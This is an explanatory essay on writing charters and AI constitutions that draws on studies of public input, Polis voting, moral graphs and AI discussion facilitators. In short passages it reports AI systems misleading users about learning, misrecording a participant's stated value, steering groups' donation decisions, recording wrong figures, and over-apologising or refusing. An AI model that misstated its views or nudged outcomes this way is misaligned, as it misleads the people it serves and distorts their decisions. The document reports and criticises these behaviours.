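Anthropic trained two small models, one on each constitution, and kept everything else the same. During training, a model writes two responses to a prompt and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. The chatbot then learns from these choices to prefer similar responses. Anthropic says using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. The first versions of both models were also very annoying to use. One answered "hey" by apologising for its harmful earlier responses, and the staff had to reduce the weight of the harmlessness data. A model's behaviour therefore depends on engineers' decisions as well as on the wording of its constitution.

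| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and knowledge (per cent correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (per cent correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point gap means people chose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reports no significant difference.

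The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, which the public text covered more. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small. On opinion survey questions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it more often declined to answer.

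None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how well such models follow individual principles. A few sample conversations suggest that the constitution had some effect, though the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. The public constitution tells the model to choose the least scary response, but people who voted for that principle may have been thinking of a threatening AI rather than scary fiction.

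In another conversation, the public model wrote that it was constantly learning and improving. This fits a principle about learning from mistakes, but it was misleading at best, so it conflicts with other principles about telling the truth. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model. Participants had approved each principle separately, and nobody had asked them what should happen when two principles conflict.

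### Is voting on statements deliberation?

Participants in Anthropic's experiment could not exchange reasons, so it was not deliberation, although Anthropic called it an online deliberation process. It was participatory in the way that Chile's first consultation was, and it improved on that consultation by having people vote on one another's ideas. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that letting participants deliberate could yield a more reflective public voice.

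A defender of Polis could answer that people learn something from reading 40 statements by strangers and can respond to a bad statement by writing a better one. In the Uber conversation, someone did write a statement about taxi service that both groups could accept. But the votes alone don't show whether anyone reconsidered or simply agreed with a milder statement.

A better defence of Polis is that it prepares people for deliberation. Small and colleagues describe its output as a map for later stages, and in Taiwan the organisers followed the online voting with face-to-face discussion before the government settled the rules. This is a good use of Polis because a group can discuss only a few questions properly, and Polis lets every member help choose them.

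The cooperative might spend little time on statements that both groups accept and that are specific enough to act on. It could then use its meetings to discuss the statements that one group accepted and the other rejected, which the consensus score ranks lowest. Anthropic's participants disagreed about the common good and individual liberty, and a constitution has to address such questions somehow. Members would still need to explain their votes, either in a meeting or through one of the methods that collect both votes and reasons.

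### What language models add, and what they get wrong

The original Polis software analyses only the votes, not the text of the statements, which is why it ran in Chinese without any changes. People still have to read and interpret the results, and a language model can help by sorting the statements into topics and summarising what each group supported. Anthropic and the Polis team had studied this idea before the constitution experiment. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes basing such summaries on the opinion groups and the statements that divide or unite them.

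Such a summary can be wrong even when every sentence sounds reasonable. Given the votes on statement Y, a model might write that members agreed to a limit of one post a day, although 38 of the 100 did not. It might say that the smaller group wanted the limit because its members felt intimidated. Votes don't include reasons, so the model has made this up unless a statement mentions intimidation. The model might also call the two groups "the treasurer's supporters" and "the critics", even though Polis grouped people by their votes on every topic, including posting and parking. Members who read those labels may start to behave like two parties.

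Sorting by topic is safer because votes stay attached to the original statements, but it still affects what people notice. A statement that members may question how officers spend money could go under finance or free speech. If the model files it under finance, the working group on the shared channels may never see it.

The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, warns in its guide of "the danger of engineering false consensus". The committee can reduce that danger by requiring every sentence of a summary to cite the statements that support it and how each group voted on them. A person or a simple program can then check the numbers. Omissions are harder to catch, so someone from each group should compare the summary with the full list of statements before the committee releases it. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so the committee would learn more from testing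 a current one on its own votes than from old error rates.

### Who writes AI constitutions in 2026

Democracy Technologies reported in 2023 that no developer had promised to abide by the results of such experiments. Yet Anthropic's participants had been told in their instructions that they would play a part in decision-making at a leading AI lab. Aviv Ovadya, who advised OpenAI on a similar programme, told the site that the biggest risk was a permanent form of "democracy washing". He also thought that companies needed time to learn how to use the results.

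Three years later, a small number of people, mostly company employees, still draft these documents behind closed doors, according to *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026). Frazier discusses Anthropic's constitution for Claude, OpenAI's Model Spec and Google DeepMind's less unified policy guidelines for Gemini. He says the companies' experiments with participation have fallen short of what such documents need. He also argues that a constitution settles little if it lists good values but leaves every hard case to undisclosed procedures. The public constitution of 2023 had the same weakness.

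Anthropic published a new, 79-page constitution in January 2026. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) writes that it neither mentions the public experiment nor incorporates any of its lessons. Any reader can easily check the first claim, but the second is harder to establish because a company can learn from an experiment without citing it. Abiri also overstates the result by saying the experiment proved that democratic input works. The experiment showed that a company could train a usable model on principles from the public, and that the model was somewhat less biased on one test.

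The constitution's format has also changed. The 2023 version was a list of short instructions, so the staff could replace it with another list. According to Abiri, the new one explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways. A Polis conversation produces statements and votes but no explanations, so it could supply only part of such a text.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that members of the public, chosen by lot, select AI constitutions rather than draft them. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing and choose three constitutions from a pool. Later councils could amend the ones already in force. Developers, research organisations and members of the public could submit candidates, but a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards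 and Innovation, would test how models trained on each text behaved. No company would have to adopt one of the three, but only companies that did could win certain federal contracts.

Unlike Anthropic's participants, the council's members would have time to study the subject and some power over the companies, but they would give up most of the writing. Companies already have staff who draft constitutions, while a group of citizens would first have to find 100,000 supporters, so most candidate constitutions would probably come from the industry the council is meant to check. Government and industry experts would also compile the briefing, and the federal body would advise on the candidates' risks. Frazier offers the plan as a brief sketch and says its details may hide fatal flaws. One improvement would be to let the council commission its own text, perhaps starting from a public vote on statements,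 and compare it with the companies' submissions.

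## Bringing conflicts of values into the open

Nobody has yet asked the cooperative's members whether free speech or protection from harassment should take priority when the two conflict. A facilitator can ask, but should first check that the members really disagree about values. A dispute that sounds moral is sometimes about a fact, or about who would bear the burden of a rule.

### Four sources of disagreement

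People may want different rules because they believe different facts, have different interests, rank shared values differently, or reject a value that others hold. A facilitator can start to tell these reasons apart by asking one question about each.

| Source | Example in the cooperative | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Critics believe the treasurer overspent without approval | If the board had approved the cost, would you still want the same rule? |
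| Interests | Officers want a limit on criticism of officers | Would you want this rule if you were the one posting? |
| Ranking of shared values | Both sides accept free speech and protection from harassment | When you can't have both, which should give way, and why? |
| A value that one side rejects | A member thinks adults should simply put up with insults | If protecting people from insults cost nothing, should the charter do it? |

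Each source of disagreement calls for a different response. Evidence such as meeting minutes may settle a dispute over facts. Members with different interests can bargain, or agree on a rule before anyone knows whom it will affect. When members rank shared values differently, concrete cases help by showing how much they disagree. If one side rejects a value outright, no balance between the two values will satisfy that side, and the group may have to settle for agreeing on a procedure for deciding.

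The answers are only clues, since few people will admit that they want a rule because it suits them, and some will not realize that this is their reason. The political theorists Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) also point out in *The Ends of Deliberation* that people's values affect what they believe, and that their beliefs affect which values they apply.

Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest in Queensland, Australia. Two groups of residents put the environment first and believed the road was damaging it. One wanted to close the road. The other wanted to upgrade it, because they thought the road helped the local community and a better surface would reduce soil runoff. A third group put the community first, saw no environmental damage and also wanted the upgrade. A facilitator who asked only about values would have expected the two environmental groups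 to vote together.

### Agreement on what counts

Members who cannot agree on a rule may still agree on what to consider when choosing one. This is meta-consensus, which Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) divide into three kinds in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*. Members can recognise one another's values as legitimate without ranking them the same way. They can accept a disputed belief as credible without sharing it. They can also agree on which options are open and how they relate to each other.

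The last kind can be defined precisely. Suppose the members order their options from loosest to strictest: no limit on posts, one post a day, a moderator who can hide posts, a moderator who can delete them. A member's ranking is single-peaked if their support falls steadily as the options get further from their favourite in either direction. A member whose first choice is no limit and whose second choice is deletion does not fit this pattern. If every ranking fits, majority votes between pairs of options cannot lead to A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Voting can therefore produce a stable winner even when members disagree completely about the best rule.

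A group can also use meta-consensus to shut people out. If most members decide that fear of one's neighbours is not a legitimate concern, they have excluded the concern of the woman who stopped posting before the discussion begins. Dryzek and Niemeyer therefore want close scrutiny of what a group's meta-consensus contains and how the group reached it. Their standard for beliefs is harder to accept. In their 2007 article, they want people to treat citizens' claims about illness from pollution as being as valid as epidemiological evidence that contradicts them. If a member says that the board never approved the roof, a cooperative can listen without giving the claim the same weight as the signed minutes.

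A constitution may need meta-consensus more than agreement on particular choices, because members will use it to settle disputes nobody has foreseen. If 45 members agree that the treasurer's critic may post once a day, they have settled one dispute. If they also agree that accountability and protection from harassment both matter, they have a starting point when someone posts photographs of a neighbour's untidy balcony. Even with meta-consensus, at least 40 members still have to vote for the same text to adopt a charter, even if it only establishes who will decide such cases.

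### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measure how well a group's preferences fit its views on the issue. Each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a few options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate two correlations. The first, *c*, compares how the pair sorted the statements, which the researchers call considerations. The second, *p*, compares how they ranked the options. Each runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A pair is consistent if the two numbers match, and its distance from a perfect match is:

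distance = |*c* − *p*| / √2

Suppose two members of the cooperative have a *c* of 0.8 and a *p* of −0.2, which puts their distance at 0.71. They agree on most of what matters but want nearly unrelated or opposing rules, and a facilitator should ask them why. Another pair scores −0.3 on both. Their distance is zero because they disagree about the rule as much as about the reasons for it. The Deliberative Reason Index combines the distances for all pairs and rises as they shrink, so a group can score well without reaching consensus.

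Twelve citizens discussed the Bloomfield Track for four days in 2000, and their index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. They already agreed on much before the discussion, but their preferences did not reflect that agreement. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims from both environmental and development campaigners for this mismatch. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums the researchers studied. In a Swedish experiment, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys.

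The biggest improvements came in forums that worked on group building first, for instance by letting participants write their own rules for the discussion. On complex issues, forums with more influence over policy tended to improve less, possibly because people behaved strategically, although only the forums with the most and least influence differed significantly. Constitution-making is complex and its results matter, so the cooperative should not count on gains like those in Queensland.

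The index is a limited test of a facilitator. Matching correlations do not prove that two people understand each other, since people who have never spoken could have them too. A high score also does not show that the group considered the right things. The forums were all in Western countries, had human facilitators, and dealt with policy questions such as the road. The cooperative could still use the surveys to find pairs of members who share reasons but not conclusions, and invite them to talk.

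### The moral graph

The index compares opinions on statements that researchers have chosen. A facilitator also needs a way to draw out values that nobody has put into words. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a chatbot to do this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted values for training AI models and thought that asking people to vote on short statements produced vague principles.

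They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from the parent of a boy who refused to do his homework. The third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If a participant gave a slogan or a rule, it asked what good the rule protected, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It kept returning to what the participant paid attention to when making such a choice. It then wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of these things, and invited corrections. The software merged cards that seemed to express the same value.

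Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it against something else, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old card to the new one and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, a method devised for web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked card.

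Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89 per cent felt well represented and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. They also wanted to know whether values held by people with relevant experience would rank highly without anyone appointing experts. On the abortion question, women who had faced the decision most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". It climbed the ranking as votes came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is one encouraging example, based on 60 conversations.

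The stories are the method's weakest part. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants who said yes may have been responding partly to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could introduce bias. An easy check would be to show other participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction.

The method also gives little help with conflicts of values that persist, which is where a constitution most needs it. Klingefjord and colleagues believe that apparent conflicts often disappear once people look behind a slogan or notice that two values belong to different contexts. They left out the conflicts that remained, which they estimated at about 4 per cent.

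One of their transcripts suggests that the interviews may have hidden other conflicts. A Christian participant who called abortion murder received a card under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate her own faith. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the researchers were collecting cards to guide a shared model. She refused again. When the chatbot asked only about her own conversations, she answered yes, "but only with fellow Christians". It then thanked her for submitting her value but did not reword the card, which therefore does not record that she rejected its assumption that users of every religion should get this help.

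For the cooperative, the interview questions are more useful than the graph. A member who demands "no censorship" might explain that they watch for signs that officers are hiding something. But a charter has to treat members as equals, and a member who learns from the graph that a majority considers their value less wise is unlikely to feel like an equal.

### Principles from written reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reasons that people have already written down. Part of the input to its method, Grounded Constitutional AI, comes from ratings in which people compared two chatbot responses and explained their choice. The rest comes from a survey in which people described, in their own words, the principles AI should follow.

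One of their examples shows why the explanations matter. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses ask for clarification, and the rater prefers the longer one because the shorter one, which asks the user to rephrase "in English", seems dismissive to them. Software that saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail.

A language model first rewrites each reason or description as one or more general principles. Software then groups principles with similar meanings, and a language model summarises the five most central ones in each group. Finally, the software scores the summaries. Summaries from ratings score well if they predict which responses people preferred, while those from the survey score well if the principles in their group are very similar. Bell and colleagues combined the top five of each kind into a constitution of ten principles.

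They compared it with a constitution from an earlier method that infers principles from choices alone. Of 51 people who read both texts in full, 41 preferred the new one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no significant preference for either set. The older method's principles scored higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A committee that tests its clauses separately could therefore misjudge how members will react to the whole charter.

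The comparison does not show that the written reasons led readers to prefer the new constitution. The new method also included the survey, in which people had been far more likely to mention safety and fairness. The older method's constitution was almost entirely about style, with principles such as giving a detailed, well-explained answer. Readers may have preferred the new text simply because it included some ethical principles.

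The scoring also makes it harder to bring conflict into the open, because a tight group shows only that people expressed similar ideas, not that others agree with them. The finished text also leaves conflicts unresolved. Under one principle, the model should imitate the style and character the user asks for, and under another, it should avoid false or harmful information. These principles conflict when a user asks the model to play a quack doctor, and the constitution does not rank them. Bell and colleagues state that the method produces only a candidate constitution, which the people concerned should discuss and ratify.

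### Free speech and harassment, step by step

The committee can take the interview questions from one method and the practice of recording reasons from the other. An AI system could then work through the conflict as follows (the cooperative and the members' answers are invented).

1. **Find the clash.** The system takes the principles that most members support and looks for pairs that could require incompatible things. It describes a situation for each pair, and members strike out any that seem far-fetched. Free speech and protection from harassment stay on the list.
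2. **Pose a concrete case.** People have already taken sides over the treasurer, so the system uses a different officer. For two weeks, a member posts three times a day that the secretary has mismanaged the garden budget. The posts are accurate. May the member continue? The system then changes one detail at a time, and members answer privately. Nearly everyone would allow one accurate post a day, and nearly everyone would stop remarks about the secretary's marriage. They disagree about repetition.
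3. **Ask each side for its reason.** Both sides get the same question in the same words. The treasurer's critic says that a single post disappears under messages about parking. The treasurer says that nobody will volunteer for a job that brings daily accusations.
4. **Restate the reason and invite correction.** The system writes that the critic opposes any limit because members need to know how officers spend money. The critic replies that this is wrong, and that one post would be enough if somebody answered it. The system replaces its sentence with the critic's. If a member rejects a second attempt, the member's own words go into the record unedited.
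5. **Return the choice to the group.** The system posts the remaining disagreement, the corrected reasons and the options that members have suggested. One member now proposes that officers answer written questions about money within seven days. The system does not rank the options or announce that the two sides are close.

The correction in the fourth step made the new option possible. A system that pressed the critic until they agreed, as the chatbot did with the Christian participant, would have lost that correction. Chwalisz and colleagues similarly favour AI that helps people express the values beneath a disagreement, and they warn against tools that soften harsh language before it reaches the listener, who, like the treasurer, may need to hear how angry people are.

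The cases the system invents can still sway the group. A case about remarks on someone's marriage makes limits look reasonable, while one about a secretary who steals makes them look dangerous. Each side should therefore write at least one case for the other to answer.

### What the text can do with a conflict that remains

Even after a good discussion, some members will put free speech first and others will put protection from harassment first. Drafters have at least five ways to deal with this.

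| Approach | Possible clause | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the values | If free speech and protection from harassment conflict, free speech comes first | One side loses every future case, including those nobody foresaw |
| Add a limiting clause | Members may speak freely, within limits necessary to protect others from harassment | Whoever decides what is necessary gains power |
| List exceptions | Members may speak freely, except to make threats or discuss someone's private life | The list leaves gaps and tends to grow |
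| Leave it to later rules | Members will adopt rules for the shared channels within six months | They may never do so, or a new majority may write the rules to suit itself |
| Agree for different reasons | Officers must answer written questions about money within seven days | The agreement may break down in a case where the reasons point different ways |

Ranking values gives the clearest guidance. Germany's constitution, for example, makes human dignity inviolable and forbids amendments that would change this. Few communities agree so firmly on one value, and the cooperative does not.

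A limiting clause is more flexible than a list of exceptions. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them in a free and democratic society, and the courts decide whether it has. A cooperative that copied this clause would need its own body to hear complaints, perhaps three members chosen by lot. Otherwise the board would decide whether criticism of the board had gone too far. A list of exceptions leaves less to judgement, but someone who wants to harass a neighbour can look for a way the list doesn't cover.

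Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg's *Deciding Not to Decide* (2011) examines the fourth approach through constitutional clauses that leave a question for the legislature to settle "by law". Deferral can make agreement easier and give people time to learn more before they commit, but the legislature may never act. South Africa's 1996 constitution addressed this risk by giving parliament three years to pass laws on equality, access to information and fair administration, with temporary provisions in the meantime. Parliament finished days before the deadline. The cooperative could likewise limit members to one post a day on any subject until they adopt another rule. This default would favour one side, however, because members who like it would have little reason to negotiate.

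In *Making Constitutions in Deeply Divided Societies* (2011), Hanna Lerner defends delay and ambiguity for societies that disagree about their basic identity, and discusses Israel, India and Ireland. Israel's parliament decided in 1950 to write a constitution chapter by chapter, after religious and secular parties had failed to agree on whether to adopt one. India's constitution tells the state to work towards a single civil code for all religions, but courts cannot enforce the provision. Israel and India both set up working democratic institutions without first settling the place of religion. Lerner recognises that such arrangements can become entrenched and restrict individual rights. Israel left marriage largely to religious authorities, which disadvantaged couples who wanted a civil wedding. In the cooperative, the woman who has stopped posting would bear part of the harm from delay.

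The fifth approach relies on what Sunstein called incompletely theorized agreements in a 1995 article of that name. People often agree on a particular result without agreeing on the theory behind it. The treasurer's critics might support the seven-day rule because it holds officers to account, and his supporters because it would end repeated posts. Sunstein sees this as a kind of respect, since the group does not have to declare anyone's deepest beliefs wrong. He also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires, and he thinks this makes much constitution-making possible. "Members shall treat one another with respect" would be an example of such a principle.

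Agreement on an abstract principle is more fragile, because people can interpret it differently. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron on religious toleration. Some Christians support it because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, and followers of John Stuart Mill support it because ideas should compete freely. Waldron argues that these are different kinds of toleration, which lead to different decisions in the disputes where the principle is needed.

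Before the cooperative votes on a clause, the facilitator can ask members privately how it would apply to the secretary and the garden budget. If the treasurer's supporters expect the posts to stop and the critics expect them to continue, the members agree on the wording but disagree about what it means. This check matters more when a language model drafts the clause, because it can quickly produce wording that nobody objects to. The members may decide to keep the ambiguity, but they should know that whoever handles the first complaint will then decide what the clause means.

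## Running the discussion

After members have explained their values individually to a human or AI interviewer, they still have to discuss them with one another. An AI facilitator has to decide what to write, when to write it and whom to address. Two large experiments published in 2026 tested such systems. In both, strangers typed to one another for ten minutes or less about matters that would not affect them afterwards.

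### How a live facilitator works

Suppose twelve members of the cooperative are discussing the limit of one post a day in a text chat. After four minutes, nine have written something like "fine by me" without giving a reason, and three have written nothing. The software sends a language model the transcript with the time of each message, a list of who is present, the minutes remaining and the system prompt, a standing instruction that sets out the facilitator's job. The model fills in a short form with its observations about the discussion, whether the facilitator should speak and, if so, what to post. Members see a message only if the model has answered yes. It might read, "Before we move on, what problem would this limit solve?"

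*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for a facilitator that worked similarly. The facilitator looked for six conditions in three-person discussions, and the researchers counted how often it reported each one.

| Condition | Response | Times reported |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree quickly or without reasons | Ask for a reason, or check that everyone really agrees | 636 |
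| Members give reasons but ignore one another's | Invite someone to react to another person's idea | 380 |
| One or two people dominate | Wait, then make room for the quiet member | 277 |
| The group is stuck between two options | Point out the options in between | 253 |
| Hardly anyone is engaged | Ask for a brief reason or value | 84 |
| The talk has drifted off topic | Lead it gently back to the decision | 52 |

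On another 1,295 occasions the model found nothing wrong. It posted roughly 880 messages across 225 discussions, about half the number of times it reported a problem, which fits its instruction to stay silent if unsure. It nearly always chose the response its instructions prescribed for the condition it identified, but the counts don't show whether it had identified that condition correctly.

The list of conditions reflects a view of what good discussion is. This facilitator treated quick agreement as a fault, which makes sense when people are going along with the crowd. But people who have already discussed the matter may simply agree, and asking them for objections wastes their time. The prompts for Parisi's facilitators all set the goal of helping the group converge on one division of a donation, and only one allowed for stable disagreement as a proper result. A charter committee should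 include that exception in its own prompt, because otherwise the system may treat members' disagreement about free speech as a problem to fix.

### When to speak, and to whom

The simplest AI facilitator posts at fixed intervals. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, it posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. It skipped a turn if nobody had written anything yet or if the last message was its own. Members can predict when such a facilitator will post, and the model doesn't have to choose the timing. However, it may interrupt a good exchange. A facilitator that waits for a condition should interrupt less, though it can miss a problem or detect one that isn't there. Neither experiment compared the two designs, and participants in both complained about interruptions.

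A system that responds only to messages has trouble dealing with silence. Parisi's facilitators had instructions not to speak again until somebody else had written, so they could do little for a group that had stopped talking. A timer could detect the silence but not its cause, because in a text chat a member who is thinking looks the same as one who has stepped away or one who is afraid to write.

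Length is easier to control than timing. Alsobay's prompt asked for messages as concise as possible, but the AI still averaged 79 words a message, while human facilitators averaged nine. Two of Parisi's AI facilitators had a limit of one to three sentences and averaged about 31 and 43 words. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but a specific limit seems to work better than a request to be brief.

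Both experiments used public messages. On average, Alsobay's AI facilitator addressed a member by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for a human facilitator. Some participants said this reminded them to contribute, but one felt pressured and singled out. Those participants were strangers who went by names such as "Red" and "Blue", but in the cooperative, all the neighbours would see the system ask the woman who stopped posting why she was so quiet.

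Alsobay and colleagues suggest private prompts as a way to reduce this discomfort and keep the shared chat clear, but did not test them. But the rest of the group cannot see what the system tells each person, and a private exchange resembles the one-to-one conversations in which AI systems have proved persuasive. The committee could limit private messages to a few fixed sentences, the same for everyone, such as an offer to post a comment without the writer's name. In a building with 60 members, though, people may well guess who wrote the comment.

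### The hidden-profile experiment

Alsobay and colleagues used a hidden-profile task, devised by Stasser and Titus, in which each member's share of the facts favours the wrong option. The groups chose between three fictional host cities, with ten facts about each. With good facts scored as plus one and bad facts as minus one, the full set of 30 gives Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only 14 or 15 facts, and Myloria scored highest in every member's set. Most of Eldoron's advantages were each known to only one member.

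The researchers recruited 1,475 people online and randomly assigned them to 281 groups. About a quarter of the groups had no help. Another quarter saw a single message at the start, which encouraged them to share what they knew because others might have different information. The rest had a facilitator, either GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, or a sixth participant who was not a professional facilitator.

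Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, 1.6 more than groups that saw the message, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They did this without writing more messages. The extra facts seem to have come mostly from people who would otherwise have added nothing new.

| Help | Everyone added a new fact | Group chose Eldoron | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron |
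|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Single message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences between conditions in the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, a rough calculation puts the AI's effect on choosing Eldoron between 23 percentage points worse and 6 points better than no help. The experiment therefore makes a large improvement in decisions unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

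In nearly two-thirds of the AI-facilitated groups, the facts members mentioned favoured Eldoron, yet fewer than a quarter chose it. Information about Myloria was much more closely associated with a group's choice than information about Eldoron. Everyone had initially preferred Myloria, which may have influenced how they interpreted later facts. Alsobay and colleagues propose that a facilitator alternate between gathering facts and pausing to evaluate them, or have the group rank its options in stages. In the cooperative, someone could post the minutes of the meeting that approved the roof costs, and the system could then ask each member to note privately whether the minutes change their view before the discussion resumes.

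This result partly applies to writing a charter. A facilitator that asks each member what they know will probably bring out more facts, even when there is no best answer to find. But the participants had no motive to hide anything. A board member who would look bad if a fact came out might not mention it, even when asked.

### Dividing money between charities

Parisi and colleagues chose a question with no correct answer. They had 879 participants, in groups of three, help decide how to divide a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split for five minutes and then privately divided the budget again. Groups that agreed more closely had more weight in the final donation.

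The first study, with 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each with only a minimal prompt. In the second, 225 groups each had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion and one with the facilitator that looked for six conditions. Both facilitators ran on Gemini. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that compares a group's disagreement with the level expected by chance, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

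| Second study, average per discussion | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Condition-based facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in members' number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

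Neither facilitator had a statistically significant effect on agreement. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive, but average agreement was slightly lower with the condition-based facilitator than with no facilitator. The summarising facilitator wrote more than the group's three members combined.

When participants compared the three rounds at the end, they still tended to prefer having a facilitator. Of those who preferred the summarising facilitator, 90 said it had made the discussion more inclusive, as did 106 of those who preferred the other. Yet members did not take part more equally. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, and warn that a facilitator can make a discussion feel fair without changing who speaks.

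The name may be a little strong, because a person can be better included without writing more, if others respond to what they say, and a message count would miss this. In the surveys after each round, people also reported feeling no more heard with a facilitator than without one. Some may have liked the facilitator for other reasons and then looked for a respectable one to give. The article also says that people trusted the process more when facilitators influenced the outcome, but none of the survey questions it prints is about trust. Its advice not to judge a facilitator by its popularity is still sound.

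In Alsobay's experiment, by contrast, an AI facilitator drew more people into the discussion. The groups were larger, so it was easier for someone to stay quiet, and each member had information that the others needed. Parisi's groups had only three people, who all had the same descriptions of the charities and were already talking freely. A facilitator probably helps most when someone has something to add but has not yet had a chance to speak.

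Parisi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Five minutes is too short for much deliberation. They also say that many groups started close to agreement, but the figure they give was measured after the discussion, when the median group without a facilitator agreed completely. The median beforehand was about 51 out of 100. Either way, a facilitator had little room to improve on what groups achieved alone. The study had no human facilitator, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better or would also have influenced the result. The extra weight for groups that agreed also gave everyone a reason to settle quickly. Members defending their own homes would not have that reason.

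### How a summary can move a group

A facilitator can affect what people agree on without changing how much they agree. In the second study, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the condition-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. Each charity's average share was a third of the budget, so the larger drop was about a sixth of that share. Gemini also seemed to favour an animal welfare charity in the first study, but every group in that study had a facilitator, so the comparison has to use groups from outside it.

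Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. It compares several facilitators across nine charities, so some differences will appear by chance, although the researchers report a probability below one in a thousand for the shifts against the women's fund. Nobody had told the facilitators to oppose the fund. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the facilitators influenced groups by repeating people's proposals, especially unusual ones.

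One transcript shows how this could happen. Three people were dividing a budget between two animal charities and one for orphans. One proposed giving them 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Another had chosen 50, 50 and nothing, but said they could easily change. The third favoured animals without giving figures. Gemini restated both divisions and asked whether the group wanted to leave the orphans out. Nine seconds later, the first person offered to accept 50 and 50. Gemini then proposed that division to the group, repeated it while waiting for each remaining reply and announced a unanimous decision about two minutes after the first figures appeared.

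The group might have ended up there anyway, since all three preferred animals, and the facilitator did ask whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. But the only proposal still under discussion was an extreme one that its author wasn't firmly committed to. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A passing remark soon scrolls off the screen, but when a facilitator repeats it clearly and without the author's hesitation, it looks like a serious option. The researchers inferred this from transcripts, and a proper test would compare facilitators that repeat figures with ones that do not.

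GPT-5 mini made cruder mistakes in another group. It opened by offering three ready-made divisions, and one participant picked one. When that person later accepted the group's average, the system counted it as their own proposal and averaged again. Four seconds before time ran out, it also recorded 40 per cent for a rainforest charity on behalf of someone who had just written 20.

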